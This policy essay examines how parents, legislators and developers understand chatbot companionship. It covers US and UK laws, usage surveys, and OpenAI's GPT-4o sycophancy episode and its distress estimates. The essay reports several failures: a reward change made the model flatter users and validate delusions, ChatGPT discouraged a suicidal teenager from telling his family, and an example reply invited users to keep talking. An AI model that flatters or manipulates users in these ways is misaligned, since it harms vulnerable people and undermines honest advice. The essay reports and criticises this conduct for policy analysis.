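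Monitoring software can correct parents who are wrong about whether their child uses chatbots. Tools that record text can also show what the child uses them for, although, like the Aura keyboard, they miss a lot.

Parents differ in how much of their children's chatbot use they want to see. In *Understanding Parents’ Desires in Moderating Children’s Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) used examples generated by a language model to explore how parents wanted to be involved and what content they wanted access to. Such work can help companies design better controls, but it can't show whether parents' beliefs about their own children are accurate, because the examples didn't come from those children.

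Monitoring can also damage the trust that leads children to confide in their parents. When OpenAI announced that parents would be able to get alerts if ChatGPT detected acute distress, Samuel Comblez of the French child-protection charity e-Enfance welcomed the plan but warned against intrusive surveillance. Comblez argued that teenagers need to know what their parents can see, and that confiding in AI instead of an adult is a sign that trust is lacking.

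An alert for acute distress exposes much less of a child's private life than a full transcript does, but parents can't learn about everyday use from it. For example, they wouldn't find out that their daughter talks to ChatGPT most evenings because she is lonely. They would find out if they read every message, but she might then move those conversations to a device they can't see.

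## What legislators and regulators assume

Legislators have to define in advance which chatbots a law will cover, while a parent can change the household rules the same evening they learn that a child confides in ChatGPT. If a law's definition covers only some chatbots, legislators have in effect assumed that the use they worry about happens on those chatbots.

### Marketing, capability and actual use

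Some definitions depend on how a company markets its chatbot. A regulator can apply such a test by reading the adverts, and it works as long as people use chatbots as advertised. Companies can easily avoid it, though, because they can remove the word "girlfriend" from an app's website without changing how the app talks. The test can also cover products unintentionally. JCOTS, Virginia's technology commission, quotes a 2024 interview in which the head of Microsoft's AI division called Copilot, the company's chatbot, a "companion", but Copilot is also built into office software.

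Other definitions depend on what a chatbot can do, such as remember earlier conversations and keep up a personal dialogue. They rest on the assumption that people get attached to chatbots with these abilities. Most leading general-purpose chatbots now have them, so legislators who don't want to regulate ordinary assistants add exemptions, which rest on further assumptions about how people use chatbots.

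A law could also depend on what people actually do with a chatbot. The FTC took this approach when it asked companies about chatbots "acting as companions". But a company can find out whether its chatbot is acting as a companion only by analysing people's conversations, and the answer may differ between users. Actual use therefore works better for triggering a particular duty, such as responding to a mention of suicide, than for deciding which companies a law covers.

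### Four definitions compared

The four measures below treat a teenager who confides in ChatGPT quite differently.

| Measure | What it covers | Status | Does it reach ChatGPT used as a confidant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 635 | Chatbots that simulate a sustained human-like relationship | Not law; went to JCOTS for study in 2026 | Arguable |
| Virginia SB 796 | Almost any open-ended chatbot with at least 500,000 monthly users | Not law; went to JCOTS for study in 2026 | Yes |
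| California SB 243 | Chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, with exemptions | In force since January 2026 | Probably, but the exemptions leave room for dispute |
| Federal GUARD Act | "AI chatbots", with stricter rules for "AI companions" | Cleared a Senate committee by June 2026; not law as of August | Yes for the general rules, arguable for the stricter ones |

HB 635 defines a companion chatbot as one that simulates a relationship by retaining data about earlier interactions or preferences, asking unprompted questions and sustaining personal dialogue. ChatGPT can do all of these. OpenAI would presumably argue that ChatGPT simulates an assistant, not a relationship. That argument would be stronger for a user who had switched off its memory, even if that user confided in it just as much. The classification matters because the bill would bar minors from any companion chatbot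 capable of encouraging self-harm, and it would be hard to prove that any large language model is incapable of that.

SB 796 covers any system that accepts open-ended input, produces replies its maker hasn't fully scripted and keeps track of a conversation. Its main assumption about use is in its size threshold, which excludes small companion apps. The version that JCOTS studied has the word "Minors" in its title but no operative provisions specific to minors.

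California's SB 243, as signed in 2025, defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do. They must give human-like responses and be able to meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. People use ChatGPT for more than these purposes, so the law should cover it. But JCOTS reports that some analysts think the long list of exemptions could exclude mainstream providers. Any ambiguity will also matter outside California, because at least seven other states have modelled chatbot proposals on SB 243.

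The GUARD Act would require all chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, and would also require companion chatbots to verify users' ages and exclude minors. As introduced, the bill defined a companion as a chatbot designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic conversation. "Facilitate" is broad enough that a court might well decide the definition covers ChatGPT. JCOTS lists the bill only as introduced, but *Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support. Policymakers Must Respond* (Figueroa, 2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously to advance it. According to JCOTS, the House has passed a different bill, the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots in general to give minors crisis resources and reminders to take breaks.

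### How much a definition by marketing misses

The most direct estimate comes from the UK AI Security Institute. A third of its 2,028 participants had used AI for emotional purposes, and it asked them which kinds of product they had used, allowing more than one answer. The paper on the underlying research, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), reports that 5% of this group had used AI designed for companionship and 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, so at least 27% chose neither. A law limited to companion products would have missed all the emotional use of about 95% of these people.

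The 5% is only about 33 people, and sampling error alone would put the true figure somewhere between 3% and 7%. Recruitment is a bigger problem. The participants matched the UK census, but they had joined an experiment that involved talking to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. People who dislike chatbots presumably didn't volunteer, so the 33% may be too high for the UK as a whole. It's less clear whether the 5% is too high or too low.

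Companion products have a larger share among people whose social use of AI is more established. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reanalyses a survey of 467 American and British adults who said they used text-based AI socially, and whose sample conversations a researcher had checked. Of these, 74.9% named a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion, 19.7% named a dedicated companion app, and 5.4% named a chatbot built into a social platform. On these figures, a definition based on how products are marketed would miss about 80% of people's main companions, rather than 95%.

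The 5% is hard to reconcile with Enock and Margetts' finding that a fifth of their sample had used an AI companion, for which they gave Replika and Character.AI as examples. In the AI Security Institute's survey, 5% of a third is under 2% of all adults. Of the companion users in Enock and Margetts' sample, 31% had used one only once or twice, but 44% used one at least weekly. That 44% is about 9% of the whole sample, still several times the institute's figure. Enock and Margetts' participants used chatbots unusually often, and some may have been thinking of ChatGPT when they answered. Others may use Character.AI for entertainment and wouldn't have counted that as emotional use in the institute's survey. Until someone asks the same people which products they use and why, the 5% is better treated as evidence that companion products have a small share than as an exact measure of it.

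Pew found that 59% of American teenagers use ChatGPT and 9% use Character.AI. These figures are weaker evidence on this point than they look, because they count any use at all, and most of the teenagers who use ChatGPT may only want help with homework. But at least a quarter of the 12% of teenagers who had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot didn't use Character.AI, since its users could account for at most 9 of those 12 percentage points.

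All these estimates count people, and time might be divided differently. If 5 out of 100 people used companion products for ten hours a month and the other 95 confided in ChatGPT for one hour, companion products would account for about a third of the time. In *Me, myself and AI*, a report for the British think tank the Autonomy Institute, Muldoon and Mullally (2025) estimate that English-language companion apps had 68 million monthly users worldwide in October 2025, counting someone who used two apps twice. A law that covered only those apps would leave out most companion use but still reach a lot of people.

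### Where Virginia's commission got its picture

JCOTS based its August 2026 report on published research and interviews with interested groups. It concluded that the distinction between companion products and other chatbots used for companionship isn't meaningful for policy. The product figures largely support this, but some other evidence in the report could mislead legislators about how common companion use is.

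A box headed "Chatbots in the News" lists seven headlines, all about harm. Five mention ChatGPT or Gemini and none mentions a companion product, which fits the commission's argument. News stories can show that such harm happens on general-purpose chatbots, but not how often.

Some of the survey figures are also easy to misread. JCOTS reports that 39% of psychologists have patients who used AI to diagnose themselves. A psychologist needs only one such patient to be counted, so the share of patients who do this could be much smaller. If each psychologist saw 30 patients and 1.6% of patients, spread at random, had diagnosed themselves this way, about 39% of psychologists would have at least one.

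JCOTS also cites a finding that 13.1% of American youth, about 5.4 million people, had used generative AI for mental health advice. The sample included young adults, whose rate was 22.2%, so the rate for minors must have been below 13.1%. Figueroa gives a newer figure of nearly one in five, or about 8 million. Both figures imply a population of roughly 42 million, so the second may be an update of the first. If so, usage grew quickly and the commission's figure was already out of date.

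To show that teenagers use mainstream chatbots as companions, JCOTS cites a British survey of "teenage users" of AI companions, aged 13 to 17, and says that 79% had used one. In that survey, by McStay and a colleague at Bangor University, the 79% was a share of everyone screened, not of the companion users. The data record, *UK national survey on teen AI companion user attitudes* (2026), confirms that the main sample consisted entirely of companion users, aged 13 to 18 and questioned in November 2025. JCOTS also calls ChatGPT these teenagers' "preferred" companion, but according to McStay, the 78% it quotes is the share who used ChatGPT, which doesn't show that they preferred it.

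Muldoon and Mullally's Autonomy survey also found that 79% had used an AI companion, but the match with this survey is a coincidence. They surveyed 1,160 British adults aged 18 to 24 through Prolific, the paid-survey website that Enock and Margetts used. Their results aren't broken down by product, so they don't help a legislator define a companion. The answers do suggest that having used a companion may mean little. Asked why they used companions, 66% chose curiosity about the technology, 50% life advice and 10% friendship. About 9% had ever had an intimate, romantic or sexual conversation with one.

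According to Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026), 52% of the teenagers who used AI companions had confided in one about something important or serious at least once. That is about 41% of all the teenagers screened. This result would have been more useful to the commission than the 79%, because it is closer to the behaviour that worries Virginia's legislators.

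None of this undermines the commission's advice to define chatbots broadly. The JCOTS report's main omission is that it cites no figures from providers' own logs on how common companion use is, although OpenAI and Anthropic had both published some by mid-2025. A legislator who relied on the report would not learn that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages.

### The ranking that put therapy first

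JCOTS tells legislators that therapy and companionship have been the top use of chatbots for two years and are also the fastest-growing use. It took this from Harvard Business Review's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026), the latest edition of a ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders, co-founder of the company Filtered.

The ranking is based on what people write online about their use of AI. Zao-Sanders (2025), in *How People Are Really Using Gen AI*, describes personally reading posts over several days and adding each relevant one to the tally for a category. This produced a list of 100 uses, each illustrated with quotations. The order reflects experts' judgments of how useful each use seemed and the scale of its impact, so a highly ranked use didn't necessarily have the most posts or the most users.

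Even a simple count of posts would be a poor measure of use, because people are more likely to write about some uses than others. Suppose that out of a million conversations with chatbots, 20,000 are about personal problems and 300,000 are about homework. If one in 1,000 of the personal conversations and one in 50,000 of the homework conversations lead to a post, there will be 20 posts about personal problems and six about homework, even though the homework conversations are 15 times as common. Growth is just as hard to infer, since a few widely read news stories about AI therapists could lead to many more posts without any change in what people do.

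The ranking also depends on how uses are grouped. Combining therapy and companionship moves them up the list, while dividing writing into emails, essays and speeches moves each of those down. In a list of 100 uses, one can come first with barely more than 1% of the total if the rest is evenly spread, so the ranking doesn't contradict OpenAI's 1.9%.

Reading posts is a good way to discover uses that nobody thought to ask about and to learn how people describe them. In *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, Zao-Sanders (2025) discusses this "social listening" alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage reports and recommends combining many sources. JCOTS used both the ranking and surveys. Its recommendations are based on documented harms and would be justified without the ranking, but people tend to remember and repeat phrases like "top use".

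### Narrow laws and broad ones

Legislators can accept that most companion use happens on general-purpose chatbots and still prefer a narrow law, because the risk to each user seems to be higher on companion products. These products did much worse in the test with simulated adolescents in crisis. JCOTS also cites research that found companion products more often claim to be sentient and engage in sexualised conversation, and that romantic chatbot apps contradict their own privacy policies.

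Broad laws also burden people who don't need them. SB 796 would require a notice every 30 minutes that the chatbot isn't human, and most of the people who saw it on ChatGPT would be doing something like fixing a spreadsheet. That would be a minor annoyance, but the bill would also require operators to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours if a user shows signs of a mental health crisis, which is a more serious burden. If one user in 1,000 is in crisis, and the software detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, there would be 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones among a million users. The bill would also require companies to identify users who are becoming emotionally dependent, which they could hardly do without analysing many private conversations.

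A narrow law is also easier to pass. McStay, who favours broader rules, concedes that a ban on sexual role-play is relatively easy to write and can win support from across the political spectrum. A law about emotional support is much harder to draft, and a well-funded developer could argue that its product falls just outside the definition. Broad laws may also face constitutional challenges in the United States, where lawyers are still debating whether the First Amendment protects what chatbots write and people's right to read it.

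Much of the case for broad laws rests on the number of users. Character.AI has about 20 million monthly users, while ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025. Even if the risk to each user were ten times higher on Character.AI, ChatGPT would still account for more than three times as many cases of harm. The tenfold difference is hypothetical, since nobody has measured it. A narrow law that covers only the products with the highest risk per user may leave out most of the people who are harmed.

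Supporters of broad laws also argue that the risk comes from how a chatbot behaves, and there is experimental evidence on this point. Kirk and colleagues altered the internal workings of one open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", so that it showed more or less personality, interest in the user and simulated emotion. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults to different versions. When conversations ended, people who talked to relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale than people who talked to relationship-avoiding ones. After a month they showed no discernible benefit to their mental or social health.

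Attachment was strongest with moderately relationship-seeking versions, not the most extreme ones. When the researchers used another model to rate 100 leading models on the same trait, scores rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was already mildly relationship-seeking, so ordinary assistants may be approaching the level that produces the most attachment. The six-point effect is modest and comes from five-to-ten-minute conversations held for a study. It doesn't show that general-purpose chatbots cause dependence.

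Evidence like this suggests regulating chatbots by behaviour instead of by product type. McStay proposes "emulated empathy", meaning that a system appears to care about the user but has no feelings. JCOTS similarly suggests covering all chatbots except those with demonstrated safeguards or with built-in limits, such as no memory between conversations. Chatbots would be neither romantic nor human-like by default, and users would need an account to turn those features on. Under this plan, legislators wouldn't have to guess which products people confide in, but they would have to specify what counts as human-like. JCOTS gives the example of using personal pronouns, which practically every chatbot on the market does.

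Figueroa, a doctor who interviews teenagers about AI, thinks the GUARD Act overlooks long-term emotional dependence. One 15-year-old boy had started asking ChatGPT questions about health symptoms that he would once have asked his mother. A ban on companions for minors wouldn't affect him unless ChatGPT counted as one. Even a broad law might do little, because asking about symptoms is an ordinary use of a general-purpose chatbot, and reminders that the chatbot isn't human or a ban on romance wouldn't change that use.

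### How regulators can learn about use

The FTC can order companies to provide information without accusing them of breaking the law. In 2025 it ordered companies including Meta, Snap and SpaceXAI to explain how they limited use by children and what they told parents about the risks. Such orders can get regulators internal records that no survey can, and sending them to several companies at once should let regulators compare products. But the answers may stay private for a long time. JCOTS, writing almost a year later, describes the orders but no findings from them.

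Regulators can also run their own surveys and choose the questions, as Ofcom did with British children. Ofcom's question about using chatbots for company was much closer to what a legislator needs than a count of people who have ever tried a companion. British regulators are paying more attention to the subject. In November 2026 the Emotional AI Lab, which McStay directs, noted that the DRCF, a forum of British regulators that includes Ofcom, had covered companions in a report on consumers and AI.

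State laws increasingly require companies to report to the government, mostly about harm. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companies to report to the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Virginia's SB 796 would have given companies 15 days to report any death, suicide attempt or severe injury linked to a chatbot, and HB 635 would have required public quarterly reports on measures such as mental health referrals.

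Such reports will be hard to interpret without figures on use. If one company makes 5,000 crisis referrals and another makes 500, the first may have a more dangerous chatbot, ten times as many users, or better software for noticing distress. A regulator would need to know at least how many people use each chatbot, how old they are, and how many talk to it about personal problems. Companies can estimate all of this from data they already hold, though the estimates would have the errors in age and labelling described earlier. None of the reporting duties that JCOTS describes clearly requires these estimates.

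Lawsuits can expose internal documents, as they did with social media companies, but they tend to concern people who have already been harmed. A bill in Congress, the SAFE BOTs Act, would commission a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. Chatbot use has changed so much since 2022 that the study's results might describe habits teenagers had already dropped.

JCOTS recommends that Virginia collect risk assessments, incident reports and user complaints, and after a year review what it has learned from them. JCOTS also notes that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee such a law.

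## What developers assumed, and how product policy changed

Developers have the conversation records that legislators lack, but one of OpenAI's first signs in 2025 that something was wrong with ChatGPT came from users' emails. That March, people wrote to Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders about incredible conversations with ChatGPT, saying it understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

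### Why a company can misread its own logs

OpenAI stored billions of messages, but its investigators were searching them for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its searches would therefore miss users who were losing touch with reality but breaking no rules.

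According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety tests that could stop a release also "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", although the company did test answers to questions about suicide and health.

Teams in the same company also want different things from its data. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the reporters that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues didn't see why that mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. That rate is the same whether people return to practise Spanish or because they have nobody else to talk to. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company pays attention to it because it shows that people find ChatGPT useful enough to come back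 to, which is probably true of most users.

A person's use can also change after they sign up. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, joined ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. He died in April. A company that classified users by their reason for joining would have counted him as someone who used ChatGPT for schoolwork.

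### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had launched it in May 2024 and updated it several times, partly to change its personality. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users.

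The update of 25 April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them too readily.

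An example with invented scores shows how training can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody wants one. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

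OpenAI checked the new version in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Among the highest-scoring candidates | They looked mostly for misuse |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily | People tend to like flattery |
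| Hands-on testing by staff | Some said it felt slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the trial |

The staff who objected included members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, who thought the new version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, software developer Willison (2025) says the biggest mistake was OpenAI's decision to go with automated tests and user trials over the staff's objections. OpenAI also says this was the wrong decision.

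OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on the tendency of models to mirror their users, but their work hadn't become part of the release process. The company also hadn't told its hands-on testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

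Users noticed almost at once. One jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. That version, from late March, was one of the updates Altman had just called too sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the sycophancy, but some remained for months.

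OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it also identified a mistaken assumption about how people used ChatGPT. People had begun to use it for "deeply personal advice", which OpenAI said it hadn't seen as much a year earlier and which "wasn't a primary focus".

Personal use probably had grown. The share of messages unrelated to work rose sharply over roughly that year, and the long-term users Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied became more expressive over time. But a company that isn't looking for personal conversations will see few of them, so OpenAI's impression is weak evidence of how common they had been. The first explanation even said that ChatGPT's purpose included helping people "make decisions", and people will naturally want help with decisions about their marriages as well as their work.

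### The removal and return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a more capable model that was less likely to validate whatever users said. Many users were upset. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o "wasn't just a tool" and had helped with anxiety and depression. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers only, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

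Altman admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much the things people liked about GPT-4o mattered to them, "even if GPT-5 performs better in most ways" (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). This suggests that the company had planned the launch as a software upgrade, expecting people to give up the old version because the new one worked better. That assumption is reasonable for someone who uses ChatGPT to fix code, but not for someone who feels that they know a particular model.

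OpenAI had reason to expect some attachment. A year earlier, its safety document for GPT-4o had reported that early testers used language that might indicate "forming connections with the model", according to Inquirer's *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o’s emotional impact*. This finding apparently had little influence on the launch plan.

The protests don't show how many people were attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But most users couldn't choose it, so the share among those who could was higher. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that February, so 0.1% of them would be about 900,000 people, or fewer if OpenAI was counting only those active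 on a given day. Some of them may have chosen GPT-4o because they liked how it wrote stories, rather than because they were attached to it.

The January announcement also shows that OpenAI had come to treat attachment as a matter of taste. OpenAI said that paying users had wanted more time to move tasks such as generating creative ideas to other models, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It had therefore given later models more personality and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. This is a fair response to users who find a cold assistant unpleasant, but a user who is becoming dependent on ChatGPT may well choose the warmest setting.

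Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some people wouldn't accept a substitute and were trying to recreate the model before it disappeared. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a campaign to save the model, still going in October. One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the trained model, but not its training data or methods, so that others could run it. Software developers have kept access to GPT-4o, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access ends in January 2027.

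### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of the share of users who showed signs of serious distress, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares into numbers of people, based on the 800 million who then used ChatGPT each week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
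|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

These rows can't be added together, because some users show more than one sign. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says that OpenAI's data suggest about three million people are affected weekly, which is roughly the sum of the rows, but the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to just under 3 million.

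For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The number of people who talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts could therefore be considerably higher than 1.2 million.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review the guides, and analysed a sample of conversations. The company accepted that it would wrongly flag some users in order to avoid missing many real cases.

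Even a few wrong flags can badly distort shares this small. OpenAI didn't publish its error rate, and it warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They point out that people prone to delusional thinking, who may be 5% to 15% of the population, are especially vulnerable to a chatbot that always agrees with them. This estimate is compatible with the 0.07%, which covers only people who showed signs of an emergency in one week, not everyone who might be vulnerable. For the same reason, the 560,000 is not a count of everyone at risk.

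The estimates also can't show whether ChatGPT causes distress. Many people have psychosis or think about suicide without ever using a chatbot, and some people with these problems will be among ChatGPT's 800 million users. To look for an effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use ChatGPT, or at least follow the same people over time. OpenAI did its analysis after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o, so the figures don't show how common these conversations were in the spring, when the default model was more sycophantic. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died, but a list of cases doesn't show how common such crises are.

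Along with the estimates, OpenAI reported that its latest update had reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the kind of distress. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies. They agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of replies. This is only moderate agreement, because they would have agreed on 50% by chance if they had judged half of the replies undesirable.

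Platformer, whose columnist discloses having a boyfriend who works at Anthropic, also criticised one of the replies that OpenAI presented as an improvement. In the example, a user says they like talking to AI more than to people. The reply encourages human connection but then includes a question about what makes conversations with the model feel better. The question invites the user to keep talking and to compliment the model.

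### What OpenAI changed

After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, such as sycophancy, as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good. In October it expanded its standard pre-release tests to cover emotional reliance and responses to possible psychosis, mania or delusions.

GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, was an early trial of this policy. OpenAI described the model as more conversational than its predecessor. On the two new tests, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 1.4% to 5.5% for emotional reliance and from 5.6% to 11.7% for mental health, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). OpenAI released the model anyway and said it would investigate.

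There is a case for that decision. OpenAI built the tests from conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, so ordinary users would see far fewer bad replies than the tests produced. The new model was also much better than the August version of GPT-5, which had broken the emotional reliance rules 31% of the time. In a small trial with real users, it did slightly better than before on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, but neither difference was statistically significant. Rare problems are hard to detect in such a trial. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, a trial with 10,000 people would include about seven of them.

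Even so, the document sets no minimum score for a model. OpenAI now measures emotional reliance before release and publishes declines in the score, a change from April 2025, but a decline doesn't automatically block a release. Its documentation for GPT-Live-1, a 2026 voice model, reports another decline in the emotional reliance score, from 0.88 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same model's self-harm score improved from 0.89 to 0.96.

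ChatGPT also began suggesting breaks during long sessions. OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use was a warning sign. In autumn 2024, it had worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. ChatGPT's humanlike voice made no difference to people's wellbeing, but the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. People who are already lonely may use it more, so using it less might not have helped them. Reminders are also easy to dismiss, and OpenAI's October announcement gave no evidence that they change what people do.

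Other changes apply once a conversation becomes dangerous. ChatGPT now passes sensitive conversations to models that OpenAI considers safer, and the company searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support.

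Risk that builds up gradually has been harder to handle. After Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It later reported that its newest models remained more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. But Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist whose laboratory at Stanford helped test GPT-5, said that although the model gave good advice about particular conditions, it still couldn't pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI has since developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise danger that only becomes clear over time. So far they cover self-harm and harm to others, but not, for example, someone who gradually stops seeing friends because ChatGPT is easier to talk to.

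### Sexual content for adults

OpenAI announced a change to its policy on sexual content before it had studied the likely effects. It had banned developers from using its models for adult content in 2021, after its experience with Replika. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, saying the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress later that month. When people objected to the change, Altman replied that OpenAI wasn't the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*).

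OpenAI planned to ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' wellbeing. Advisers warned about compulsive use and emotional dependence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. There were also doubts about whether OpenAI could keep minors out. In March 2026 the company indefinitely shelved its plan to allow erotica. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from those three groups.

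OpenAI now says it wants to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Doing the research first is sensible, but OpenAI chose to do so only after announcing the product and delaying it twice. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date in September.

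Other developers have set different limits. Microsoft's head of AI, who had once called Copilot a companion, said in October 2025 that the company wouldn't build services that provide erotica. Anthropic published its analysis of emotional conversations with Claude four months before OpenAI published its estimates of distress, but the two companies measured different things, so their results can't be used to compare the chatbots' safety. Character.AI and Replika openly market companionship, so they have reason to expect users to become attached.

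### Whether OpenAI knew

Critics argue that OpenAI understood the danger and chose engagement. There is strong evidence that some people there understood it. In 2020, when Replika was using OpenAI's technology, the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff argued about whether to keep supplying Replika, and some thought adults should be free to do as they liked. Krueger told reporters that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

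Engagement also seems to have influenced decisions. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o won its user trial partly because people came back to it more often. In October 2025, after the release of the safer GPT-5, Turley told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". The goals in an accompanying memo included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The Decoder mentions a leaked strategy paper from early 2025 that presented ChatGPT as a "super assistant" whose competitors included human interaction.

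Other evidence counts against the idea that OpenAI deliberately harmed users for profit. It withdrew the April update within days, even though the update had raised daily use in the trial. But vocal users hated the update, so keeping it could also have hurt the business. OpenAI then made GPT-5 less validating and published estimates of users' distress that were bound to produce bad headlines. A researcher on the study with MIT described that study as "going into the darkness", because OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before.

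The lawsuits make stronger claims, which no court has yet decided. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI shortened its safety testing and told the model not to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed self-harm. If the company gave that instruction, it may have wanted to keep people engaged, to avoid abandoning someone in a crisis, or both. In October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and dependency. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment on the mental health cases while the courts establish the facts.

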